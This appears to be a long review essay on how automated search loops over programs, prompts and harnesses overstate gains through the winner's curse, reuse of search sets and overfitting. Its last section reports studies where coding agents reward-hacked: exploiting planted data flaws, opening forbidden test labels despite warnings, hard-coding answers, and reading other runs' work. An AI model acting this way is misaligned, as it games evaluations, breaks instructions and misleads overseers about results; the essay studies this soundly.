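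Most of the search also didn't lead to the winning program, which was typically only six edits from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on contest problems. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew during nearly every run. Some may be routine lines that many versions need, so the figure doesn't mean that 30% of the ideas were repeats. Still, a model given only a few past programs has little information about what earlier edits removed. Giving it the full history might reduce repetition, but nobody seems to have measured this.

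To test numerical tuning, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from partway through the mathematical runs, froze their structure, and adjusted their numbers with a standard optimiser, using only 24 evaluations per program. The tuned program matched or beat the run's final best score in 13 of the 15 cases where they compared the two. In one geometry problem, the full search had reached 0.521 and the tuned program reached 0.886.

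The search was still necessary because it found the structure that the optimiser started from. But the result suggests a more efficient division of work, in which the language model looks for new structures and an ordinary optimiser sets the numbers. Centaur's results suggest the same. In AutoTTS, an optimiser could tune the constants in the controller's formulas within the replay environment, though it could also overfit them to AIME24.

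### Evolution against repeated sampling

If most of a search is wasted, a much simpler method might do as well. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests two simple methods. In independent sampling, a language model writes many programs from the same prompt, and the best one is kept. In sequential sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, then is given a random selection of those that ran successfully and writes another batch. Neither method gives high-scoring programs a better chance of being used as parents.

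They compared these methods with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and gave each method a budget of $20 per problem. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and prompts with little expert advice.

| Method | Better than ShinkaEvolve | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential sampling | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Sequential sampling is therefore competitive with ShinkaEvolve, while independent sampling lost more often than it won. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem because of the expense, so a second run could change several of these results. Both simple methods were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve. On ten programming-contest problems, where each method generated 50 programs, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

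How a problem was set up mattered more than the search method. One problem is to find the smallest possible upper bound on a quantity from Fourier analysis. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods matched 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

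Prompts also affected the results. On a problem about packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve found its best published result in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three without them. A system can therefore appear to search better because its prompt contains more knowledge. The same caution applies to AutoTTS, whose prompt contained a lot of design advice.

These tests don't establish what happens with much larger budgets. On the problem of how many spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, while the $20 searches reached between 402 and 438. AlphaEvolve probably had far more compute and expert guidance, so the gap could come from the compute, the guidance or the search method. Gideoni and colleagues point out that in later work on formal proofs, a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

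The Meta-Harness result seems to conflict with these findings, because an agent with access to past attempts clearly beat independent attempts there. One likely reason is that a failed harness leaves a long record of what went wrong, while a failed circle packing returns little more than a number. A history should help most when the agent can use it to learn why a candidate failed. AutoTTS probably falls somewhere between these two cases.

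### Exact scores and estimated scores

AlphaEvolve's matrix method and the AutoTTS controller also differ in what their scores mean. A computer can expand the matrix method's 48 products and check that they give the right answer for every pair of matrices. If the checker is sound, a method that passes is correct, no matter how many attempts failed before it. The program that searches for the method therefore needs to succeed only once, even if it fails from most random starting points.

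For such problems, it is safe to choose the result with the best score, and the same is true of other mathematical constructions. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes how AlphaEvolve found better "gadgets", small structures that researchers use to prove that a problem is hard to solve. Once someone has verified a better gadget, an existing proof framework turns it into a stronger general theorem.

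The checker has to be strict, though. In the circle-packing problem, AlphaEvolve's total of 2.63586 and ShinkaEvolve's 2.63598 differ by less than one part in 20,000. A checker that let circles overlap by a rounding error could accept an invalid packing as a new record.

AutoTTS, by contrast, produces a controller that people will use on questions it hasn't been tested on. The controller's accuracy on AIME24 only estimates its accuracy on those questions, so a lead on AIME24 may shrink on new problems.

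Gideoni and colleagues saw this when they moved from mathematical bounds to scaffolds, programs that call a language model several times to answer a question. They used three search methods to design scaffolds on AIME24, then tested the best scaffolds on AIME25. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for these scaffolds and by about 5% for simple majority votes, which beat all the searched scaffolds on AIME25. When they repeated the AIME24 test ten times instead of three, the best scaffolds' scores there fell too, so part of the scaffolds' original lead had been luck.

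Contest problems have the same weakness, even when a program always gets the same score on the same test cases. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had improved on the public cases and tested them on the private ones. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's changes raised the private rating by 1,606 points, while ShinkaEvolve's lowered it by 1,610 despite a better public score.

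Borg's 0.7% is also an estimate, but it comes from more than a year of using the scheduling rule for its intended work. The figure could change if Google's workload changes. The autoresearch speed-up is weaker evidence because it comes from a handful of training runs, though they used a larger model than the one the agent had worked on.

Some algorithms can also have exact guarantees. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes how teams of agents can improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy and chemistry. Formal verification uses a computer-checked proof to show that a program or a piece of mathematics meets a precise specification. It could show that an AutoTTS controller never opens more than 64 branches, but not that the controller will answer 60% of next year's competition problems correctly,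 because that depends on the problems and on what the language model writes.

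## Why the best measured score overstates a candidate's quality

When a loop tests several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, it tends to keep a lucky one. That candidate's score is too high on average, even if the agent follows every rule and the evaluator makes no mistakes. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives a formula for its size and compares it with results from real loops.

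### Separating quality from luck

The formula describes one round, in which a loop tests *K* candidates against the current program. A candidate's true gain, Δ, is how much more accurate it is than the current program over all the problems it might face. The loop can measure the gain only on the search set. For candidate *k*,

measured gain = Δₖ + *c* + *η*ₖ.

The term *c* is an error that all the candidates share. The evaluator compares each candidate with the same current program on the same problems, so if that program happens to do badly on them, every candidate looks better than it is. The term *η*ₖ is luck specific to candidate *k*, such as when the search set happens to contain a few problems that suit it.

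Hu and Tang assume that the true gains and both kinds of error are independent and normally distributed, that the errors average zero, and that each round uses fresh problems. They also assume that nobody tampers with the scores.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *s* | Standard deviation of the candidates' true gains |
| *e* | Standard deviation of the candidate-specific luck |
| *σ* = √(*s*² + *e*²) | Standard deviation of the measured gains around the average that all the candidates share |
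| *h*² = *s*²/*σ*² | Share of that measured variance that reflects real differences |
| *κ*_K | Expected value of the highest of *K* random draws from a standard normal distribution |

The value of *κ* is 0 for one candidate, 1.03 for four, 1.16 for five and 2.25 for fifty.

The shared error raises or lowers every candidate equally, so it has no effect on which one wins. Without it, the measured gains follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and the winner should lie *σκ*_K above the average. Only part of that lead is real. If a candidate scores *x* points above the average, the best estimate of its true lead is *h*²*x*, so the winner's true lead averages *h*²*σκ*_K. The difference between the measured and the true lead is

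expected overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × *σ* × *κ*_K.

The shared error adds nothing here because it averages zero on fresh problems.

Animal breeders use the same relationship. If they breed from the largest animals in a herd, the offspring exceed the herd's average size by only a fraction of the amount their parents did, because part of the parents' size came from good feeding or chance.

*κ* is zero when there is only one candidate, so testing a single program once on fresh problems gives an unbiased score. The overstatement also disappears if there is no noise. If all the candidates are equally good, *h*² is zero and the winner's entire lead is due to luck.

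### Five candidates and 30 problems

Suppose a loop tests five candidates on 30 problems, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points. Any two candidates get different results on about three of the 30 problems, which gives candidate-specific noise of about 4.1 points. Then

*σ* = √(2² + 4.1²) ≈ 4.6 points, and *h*² = 2²/4.6² ≈ 0.19.

The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is about 4.6 × 1.16 = 5.3 points. Only 19% of that lead, or about 1.0 point, is real. The other 4.3 points are luck and would disappear on a new set of problems.

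These numbers are invented, not estimates for AutoTTS, whose true spread and noise could be quite different. They show how the result depends on the number of problems and candidates. The table keeps the true spread and the rate of disagreement between candidates the same.

| Problems | Candidates | Winner's measured lead | Real part | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
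| 30 | 50 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| 300 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 300 | 50 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

Testing 50 candidates instead of five doubles the overstatement, but it also doubles the real lead. Under these assumptions, the candidate with the highest score is still the best choice, and searching longer still helps, but the winner's score overstates its quality.

The table also shows that using ten times as many problems improves the winner about as much as using ten times as many candidates. With 30 problems and 50 candidates, the winner's true quality is 2.0 points above average. With 300 problems and five candidates, the winner is just as good, and its measured score is far closer to its true quality.

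### Loops in which most changes do harm

Many loops accept the best candidate only if it appears to beat the current program, which can make the bias worse. Suppose a single candidate is truly 4 points worse than the current program and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 4 points. The candidate has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. When it does, noise has raised its score by an average of about 6.1 points, so the loop records a gain of about 2 points for a change that lowers the true score by 4.

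Harmful candidates were common in Hu and Tang's experiments, where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction on the search set. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 problems that the search did not use.

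The starting instructions were single sentences such as "Classify the question." The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4–39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. The average rewrite lowered held-out accuracy by between 0.2 and 13.5 points. Using a stronger model to write the instructions made little difference.

To check the formula, Hu and Tang repeatedly split the 600 problems into a small mock search set and a larger remainder, picked the best candidate on the first and measured its lead on the second. With 16 problems in the mock search set, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead remained on the other problems. The formula's predictions of this share were off by about 6 percentage points on average. It overestimated the share where a few rewrites were disastrous, because it assumes normal distributions, in which such extremes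 are very rare.

### What small search sets did to the final score

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study with hypotheses they had written down in advance. The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving maths problems (GSM8K). Each loop reused one search set for all 20 rounds. The table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points. Inflation is the final instruction's score on the search set minus its held-out accuracy.

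| Model and task | Real gain, 16 problems | Inflation, 16 problems | Real gain, 256 problems | Inflation, 256 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | +13.7 | 17.3 | +24.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | +14.0 | 16.6 | +20.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | +1.5 | 19.6 | +3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 search problems and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the loops with 16 problems raised their own scores by 12.5 points on average while held-out accuracy fell slightly, so anyone who looked only at their logs would think they had worked well.

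A larger search set also led to better instructions on TREC, but not reliably on the other two tasks. That would make sense if few of the proposed rewrites were good, because better measurement helps a loop find a good candidate only if one has been proposed.

Starting from a competent instruction left even less room for real gains. Hu and Tang took an instruction from an earlier run of Qwen3.5-4B and had the model improve it further. With 16 search problems, the average recorded gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the held-out changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 problems, the recorded gains fell to 6.0 and 3.6, while the held-out gains rose to 4.6 and 2.0. A loop that works on an already strong program is therefore more likely to be choosing between candidates that hardly differ, which is when luck matters most.

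### A good result with an inflated score

Hu and Tang found the same bias in GEPA, a published system that improves prompts. GEPA uses failures on training examples to propose new instructions, then returns the program with the best score on a validation set, which serves as its search set. The table shows the recorded and real gains after 1,000 scored attempts, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Recorded gain, 16 problems | Real gain | Recorded gain, 256 problems | Real gain |
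|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

On TREC, the smaller search set doubled the apparent gain without making the chosen program worse. One reason is that testing each candidate on only 16 problems left GEPA enough attempts to propose about ten times as many new instructions, and the extra search seems to have made up for the less reliable choice. An inflated score is therefore not evidence that the candidate is bad.

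The other optimiser they tested, MIPROv2, did not have that compensation. It chose from nearly the same list of proposed instructions whichever search set it used. On TREC, its choice improved held-out accuracy by 5.8 points with 16 search problems and by 11.4 points with 256.

These figures are no reason to doubt GEPA's published gains, which its developers measured on separate test sets. Hu and Tang tested only instructions for classification and maths, but the same bias should appear when a loop chooses between controllers or harnesses, because it comes from choosing the best of several noisy scores. Its size depends on the candidates and the problems, so a figure such as 13 to 20 points doesn't carry over to AutoTTS.

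### Stable scores and the wrong winner

A score can also appear stable long before a search has found the best candidate. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) describes, for example, a search by the company CoreThink AI that combined small language models and ordinary code into reasoning programs. The search kept 213 programs and ranked them on more and more of its 109 examples.

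In the original run, the leading program's accuracy was 81.4% after 10 examples and stayed there. But the program that scored best on all 109 examples didn't enter the leading group until the hundredth example. Until then, the search favoured a different program with nearly the same score. When Bhat reshuffled the examples many times, the best program was reliably in the leading group after 70 examples.

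The best program is only known to be best on the same 109 examples, so part of its lead may be luck. The practical loss from choosing the other program could also be tiny. Still, the case shows why a flat accuracy curve isn't enough to conclude that one candidate is better than its rivals.

### Reusing the same search set

The formula assumes fresh problems in each round, but most loops use the same search set throughout. A candidate that scored well by luck then becomes the current program and keeps its inflated score.

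Suppose the starting program's true accuracy is 60% and it scores exactly that. In the first round, candidate A also has a true accuracy of 60% but scores 68%, so the loop accepts it. In the second round, candidate B has a true accuracy of 64% and scores 65%. The loop rejects B because its score is lower than A's. The loop has now recorded a gain of 8 points without improving true accuracy, and has rejected a candidate that would have improved it by 4 points.

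Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It works against the winner's curse in one respect, because an inflated current score makes later lucky candidates harder to accept. But the inflation from earlier lucky candidates remains, and each new one accepted can add more. The table shows the average overstatement, in points, of the total gain at different stages of their main study.

| Search problems | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
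|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Most of the overstatement appears in the first few rounds, and it grows more slowly after that. This fits lock-in, and so do the individual decisions. With 16 problems, the measured gains of candidates accepted in the first round were too high by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 that the model predicts for accepted candidates. For candidates that later replaced an already selected instruction, the measured gains were too high by 5.2 points, whereas the model predicts 9.7 for fresh problems. The agreement in the first round is partly luck, because the predictions for single tasks were off by up to 6 points.

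It is less clear that lock-in makes the final program worse. Hu and Tang drew a new search set in every round, which should prevent lock-in, but the final gain didn't improve. They tried this in only one setting, with three runs.

The formula leaves out another effect of reuse. An agent that can study the search problems can tailor its candidates to them. Hu and Tang prevented this in their main study by taking the example mistakes from a separate pool. In AutoTTS, however, Claude Code reads a trace for every search problem, so a controller could fit AIME24 too closely even if the loop produced only one candidate. Nobody can tell this overfitting from a lucky choice by looking at the final scores alone.

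The formula also underestimated the overstatement for GEPA, which repeatedly tests new programs on the same problems. After 2,250 attempts on TREC with 16 search problems, the formula predicted an overstatement of 14.1 points, but the actual one was 26.5. Hu and Tang point out that GEPA had already used those problems to decide which programs to keep in its pool.

### PersonTTS on new problems

PersonTTS shows how large the drop can be for controllers. For each user profile, Wang and colleagues test six controllers, an initial one and five new ones, on the search problems. They keep the one with the highest joint satisfaction rate, which is the share of runs that meet all the user's limits.

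The full system also has an experience bank of controllers from searches for 100 other profiles, and it starts each new search from the controller whose profile is most similar to the new one. The agent also gets a written guide with lessons from those searches. The table gives average rates, in percent, over 20 new profiles.

| Method | AIME24–25 (search) | AIME26 (held out) | HMMT24 (search) | HMMT25 (held out) |
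|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel-Probe with refinement | 10.2 | 9.4 | 19.3 | 11.5 |
| AutoTTS controller, β = 1 | 35.6 | 35.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| PersonTTS without earlier experience | 85.6 | 79.2 | 87.0 | 69.2 |
| Full PersonTTS | 96.6 | 83.9 | 90.9 | 77.3 |

The full system loses 12.7 points on AIME and 13.6 on HMMT when tested on held-out problems. It still scores far above the other methods, so most of its advantage is real. But those methods weren't designed to meet these limits, so the comparison favors the full system.

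Some of the drop could come from harder held-out problems, which would make the users' accuracy limits more demanding because Wang and colleagues set those limits from results on the search problems. Parallel-Probe and the AutoTTS controller offer a rough check, because the PersonTTS search didn't tune either of them. Their rates hardly changed on AIME, which suggests that AIME26 isn't much harder. On HMMT, Parallel-Probe lost 7.8 points, so difficulty may account for more than half of PersonTTS's drop there.

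This check has weaknesses too. AIME24, part of the AIME search set here, also guided the original AutoTTS search. A method that meets only the most lenient limits may meet them easily on both sets, so its rate can stay the same even if the problems get harder. PersonTTS meets far more of the demanding limits, perhaps some of them only narrowly, and a few harder problems could make it miss those.

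The experience bank gives a clearer comparison, because the held-out problems stay the same while only the size of the bank changes.

| Controllers in the bank | AIME24–25 (search) | AIME26 (held out) | HMMT24 (search) | HMMT25 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92.2 | 80.3 | 86.2 | 86.1 |
| 60 | 94.5 | 81.4 | 87.4 | 85.9 |
| 100 | 96.6 | 83.9 | 90.9 | 77.3 |

On AIME, a larger bank of controllers improved both the search rate and the held-out rate. On HMMT, going from 20 to 100 controllers raised the search rate by 4.6 points but lowered the held-out rate by 8.8 points. Choosing the bank size by search rate would have meant picking the worst of the three sizes for new HMMT problems. Differences in difficulty can't explain this, since all three banks faced the same 30 problems.

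Overfitting through the bank is a plausible explanation, because each stored controller had already won a search on the same 30 HMMT24 problems. With five new candidates for each of 100 profiles, those earlier searches had scored about 500 candidates. A stored controller can bring its fit to those problems into the new search, and a larger bank makes it easier to find one that scores well on them.

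The fall could also be due to chance. Nearly all of it came between 60 and 100 controllers. Wang and colleagues averaged results over several samples of the smaller banks, but there is only one full bank. The trend was also the opposite on AIME, which has twice as many search problems, so a larger bank isn't harmful in general.

### Why AutoTTS shows no average overstatement

AutoTTS also chose its final controller by its score on the search set, so we would expect its advantage to shrink on new problems. Raw accuracy can't show whether it shrank, because every method does worse on the harder HMMT25 problems. A better test is the controller's lead over SC@64, the full majority vote. The table shows this lead in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies that Zheng and colleagues report at β = 1.

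| Model | Lead on AIME24 (search) | Average lead on AIME25 and HMMT25 (held out) | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.5 | +1.05 | −1.55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.1 | +6.25 | −8.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.5 | +0.35 | +3.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.4 | −0.15 | +5.55 |
| Average | +1.6 | +1.9 | −0.3 |

On average, the lead was slightly larger on the held-out problems. The two larger models lost nearly all of their lead, as the winner's curse would predict, but the two smaller models' leads grew by more than enough to offset this. Singling out the larger models after seeing these results would again be selecting by luck, so the average is the fairer figure.

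Having just five candidates only partly explains the small bias. The factor *κ* is 1.16 for five candidates and 2.25 for fifty, so, all else equal, a search with ten times as many candidates would have only about twice the bias. In the invented example above, five candidates were enough to overstate the score by 4.3 points. AutoTTS also had more than five options, because it chose β along with the controller.

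Large real differences between the controllers would reduce the bias more. The first controller stopped too early and was clearly less accurate than later ones, so the five were not nearly equal. The noise may also have been low. Each score averages 64 draws for each of four models, and all the controllers count votes from the same stored branches, so they should often reach the same answer. If the true spread were 6 points and the noise 2, the formula would give an expected overstatement of only 0.7 points for five candidates. The paper reports neither the spread nor the noise, so this is only a possible explanation.

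AutoTTS may also have been lucky. The winner's curse is an average effect over many searches, and Zheng and colleagues report only one. In the invented example, the winner's luck varies by about 3 points between searches, so an occasional search would show no overstatement.

The held-out results are also noisy. The controller's average lead is 0.9 points on AIME25 and 2.8 on HMMT25, although neither benchmark was used to choose it. An overstatement of one or two points would be hard to detect against differences of that size, so the data are consistent with a small winner's curse or none. But they make it unlikely that the controller's average advantage comes mainly from choosing the luckiest candidate on AIME24.

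### Harnesses that do worse on a new benchmark

A candidate can also fail on new tasks even when it wasn't picked from several for a lucky score. *TransHarness*, the study of overfitting in harness search, tested only one new harness in its reproduction of Meta-Harness. The search used 100 software tasks, and the test used the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark drawn from entirely different code repositories.

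The new harness solved 2.0 percentage points more of the search tasks than the original, but the success rate on DeepSWE fell from 73.2% to 69.0%. With one candidate, *κ* is zero, so the formula predicts no overstatement. More likely, the agent made changes that suited the search tasks but worked less well elsewhere. The reproduction is a much smaller search than those of Lee and colleagues, so it doesn't show how their harnesses would do on DeepSWE.

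*TransHarness* explains why improving a strong agent is difficult. If the original agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the new harness rescues a share *r* of its failures but spoils a share *q* of its successes, then

net gain = (1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *q*.

The original agent succeeded in 73.2% of runs. The new harness turned about 47% of the failures into successes and about 23% of the successes into failures, so the success rate changed by 0.268 × 0.47 − 0.732 × 0.23, a loss of about 4 points. To break even at this original success rate, the first percentage would have to be 2.7 times the second, but it was only about 2.1 times.

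Part of this turnover is ordinary variation between runs. The original harness solved 80, 83 and 85 of the 113 tasks in three runs, so some tasks would switch from failed to solved, and others from solved to failed, even if it were rerun unchanged. This variation also makes the 4-point loss less certain than it looks.

TransHarness tries to avoid overfitting by adding advice that applies only in specific situations and tells the agent to check the current task's requirements. It uses recorded runs to reject advice that would apply almost everywhere. On DeepSWE, the resulting harness fixed about as many failed runs as the Meta-Harness version but caused far fewer successful runs to fail, for a net gain of 3.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 8.8.

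Advice based on more evidence also seemed to work better. On DeepSWE, harnesses built from 25 and 50 source tasks scored 3.2 and 2.4 points below the original, while those built from 75 and 100 scored 1.2 and 3.2 points above it. The 100-task version used a somewhat different selection procedure, though, so the number of tasks may not be the only cause.

The paper's headline scores are also subject to the winner's curse. *TransHarness* reports results for six combinations of model and harness on each of two benchmarks, and highlights the highest score on each: 76.4% on DeepSWE and 95.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Both are probably slightly higher than those combinations would score on similar new tasks. The full set of results is better evidence for the method because it doesn't depend on selecting the highest score. The evolved harness beat the original in all 12 comparisons, by between 1.1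 and 7.9 points, though the comparisons aren't independent because they share tasks and models.

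## When the agent influences the test or makes the choice

The winner's curse appears even when the agent only proposes candidates, outside code scores them, and a fixed rule picks the winner. In many loops, the agent may also try versions that nobody counts, affect the scores of its own candidates, or choose which one to submit. These are all forms of self-selection, because the agent that wrote the candidates also influences which one people keep or report.

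If nobody counts the trials, each score is still correct, but readers can't tell how much luck contributed to the best one. If the agent influences the score, the score becomes misleading. An agent that chooses by judgement instead of by score can make the result better or worse, depending on whether it judges quality more accurately than the score measures it.

### Trials that nobody counts

AutoTTS recorded five controllers, one per round. But Claude Code could also compare versions in its sandbox and commit only one, so the final program wouldn't show the others. The agent is supposed to describe the alternatives in a closing summary, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how many it tried. It had time to try many, since replay needs no model calls and the rounds lasted 32 minutes on average.

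The missing number matters because a correction for the winner's curse depends on how many candidates the agent tried. Suppose all versions of a controller are equally good, and their scores vary only by luck, with a standard deviation of 3 points. In each of five rounds, the agent privately scores ten versions on the search problems and submits the best one. The loop then records only five scores, even though the winner is the best of 50 versions.

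| Quantity in the invented example | Points |
|---|---|
| Average overstatement of the five recorded scores | 4.6 |
| Overstatement of the best recorded score | 6.7 |
| Correction calculated from the five recorded scores | 2.0 |
| Overstatement that remains after the correction | 4.7 |

The correction removes less than a third of the error, for two reasons. It accounts for five candidates instead of 50. It also underestimates the noise, because each recorded score is already the best of ten and such scores lie close together, with a standard deviation of only about 1.8 points.

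Significance tests have the same weakness. An analyst who compares five candidates with a baseline might require a 1% significance level for each, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%. If those five were picked from 50 independent candidates, the chance that at least one of the 50 passed by luck would be about 40%.

The effect in AutoTTS was probably smaller. Versions of one controller share most of their code and vote over the same stored branches, so chance affects their scores in similar ways, and 50 near-copies give far fewer than 50 independent chances at a lucky score. The agent is also prompted for the simplest version that does well rather than the one with the highest score. If the sandbox used only AIME24, the results on AIME25 and HMMT25 need no correction for the number of trials.

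An agent can experiment freely without making the count inaccurate if it can't calculate the score that guides the search. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent for machine-learning competitions. Its workers may run small experiments before they submit a program, and they have the labels for 80% of the available data. A separate process scores each submission on another 10%, whose labels stay hidden, and those scores guide the search. A worker can still overfit the training data, but each score that guides the search comes from one recorded submission.

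### Shortcuts in the data

In the second form of self-selection, an agent can raise its score without hidden trials by exploiting a flaw in the test. A rule that keeps the best score will then favour the candidate that exploits the flaw most. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do this when the exploit is optional. The researchers gave coding agents three synthetic prediction tasks, instructions modelled on autoresearch and a public test set to optimise against. They withheld a second test set that did not have the flaw.

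In the first task, many rows come from the same source, such as one user or device. A row from source *e* has the target

*y* = *βᵀx* + *b*ₑ + noise.

An agent can learn the first term from the row's features *x*. The second term, *b*ₑ, is an offset specific to each source and unrelated to the features. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so a program can estimate the offset by averaging each source's training targets. The hidden test contains only new sources, which have no training targets to average.

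The second task's training data contains near-duplicates of the public test rows, so a program can copy their targets. In the third task, the labels are coin flips, so no legitimate method has an expected accuracy above 50%. A program can score higher on the public test only by fitting chance patterns in its labels.

The public test labels are in a file that the agent can open. The instructions forbid using them except through the evaluator, but nothing enforces this.

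Seven agents each attempted 180 runs. Half of the runs included a warning against leakage, duplicates, overlapping sources and similar shortcuts. Two language models judged whether each final program's score came from reward hacking, and they concluded that it did in 57.1% of their verdicts.

| Agent | Judged as hacking, standard prompt | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
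| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| Average | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The warning lowered the average by only 6.2 points, and much of that drop came from GPT-5.4. Kimi's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in 99 of 178 runs. In the runs where it did log experiments, the rate was 46.8%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made almost no difference. Without this step, 55.6% of runs were hacks, compared with 56.3% with it.

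These figures are a better measure of inflated scores than of dishonesty. Under their instructions, the judges count a program as a hack if it does much better on the public test than on the hidden one because of the planted flaw, even if the agent reached it by ordinary optimisation. For example, averaging a user's past results is sensible if the program will serve the same users, and in the standard prompt the agent is told to get the lowest error, with no mention of new users. The runs with the warning are therefore better evidence that agents disregard instructions, and the rate in those runs was still 54%.

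The agent's intent hardly matters when choosing a candidate. In the regression tasks, error was higher on the hidden test than on the public one by a median of about 1.0 for programs judged to be hacks and 0.012 for the others. The judges saw the hidden scores, so this doesn't independently confirm their verdicts, but it does show how misleading the public scores were.

The hacking rate was much lower on the coin-flip task (16.3%) than on the tasks with shared sources (82.5%) or near-duplicates (72.5%). But agents on the coin-flip task often opened the test labels and used them to compare models or search for good combinations. Prasad and colleagues didn't count this as hacking if the final program contained no leak and scored near chance on the hidden test. It still broke the rules, and it let the agents run uncounted trials against the public test.

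The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. In preliminary runs of the original autoresearch task, five agents showed no cheating, even under pressure to produce strong results for a funding demonstration. Prasad and colleagues then tried PostTrainBench, in which an agent trains a small language model to do well on a benchmark. When they removed four rules against specific forms of cheating, the agent cheated in four of five runs. These trials were small, but they are a reason not to apply the 57% figure to AutoTTS, whose task has no planted shortcut.

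### Memorised answers and a held-out split

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, found a similar flaw that nobody had planted. They wanted a program for an app that checks people's recitation of the Quran from memory. The program takes a noisy speech-recognition transcript, identifies the verses recited, and splits the text by verse. It should also reject recordings that aren't recitation. The score is the sum of the error rates for these three tasks, so lower is better, and an empty program scores 2.0.

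Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each worked on this task in three runs, with up to 30 experiments or one hour per run. In the first study, the agents optimised their programs on all 258 recordings. The evaluator's failure report also printed the expected verse numbers when a program got a recording wrong.

All six runs arrived at much the same algorithm. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, refused to add special cases for single recordings, and described the remaining failures as "structurally unwinnable". Codex ran for longer and turned many of its remaining failures into special cases. Its final programs contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One Codex program checked for a particular garbled transcript and returned the answer for it. The instructions didn't forbid special cases like these.

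For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues kept 107 recordings as a held-out set and told both agents that it existed. They also removed the expected answers from the failure report and isolated the runs from one another. The table shows average scores.

| Measure (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, search set | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, search set | 0.069 | 0.020 |
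| Second study, held-out set | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Second study, held-out set, without the rejection error | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex no longer wrote verse numbers into its code, and its tenfold lead disappeared on the held-out recordings. Its overall score there was worse only because one of its programs failed to reject a recording it should have. The held-out set has only two such recordings, so missing one adds 0.5. On the other two jobs, Codex's programs did better than Claude Code's and varied less between runs.

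An agent that is willing to exploit the score can therefore still produce a good algorithm. Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected Codex's work to transfer poorly, but most of it transferred well. The first study's search scores were still useless for comparing the two agents, because Codex's extra lead came largely from memorised answers. Three runs per agent are too few for either study to show how these products behave in general. The second study also changed four things at once, so it can't show which change stopped the memorisation.

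Information also passed between runs. One Codex run used the project's shared version history to read earlier logs and a solution that a Claude Code run was still writing. Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs" in its own long-term memory without being asked. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the contaminated runs from the second study and repeated them. When a run can read another run's results through shared files or memory, its own log can leave out part of the search, even if the agent logs every experiment.

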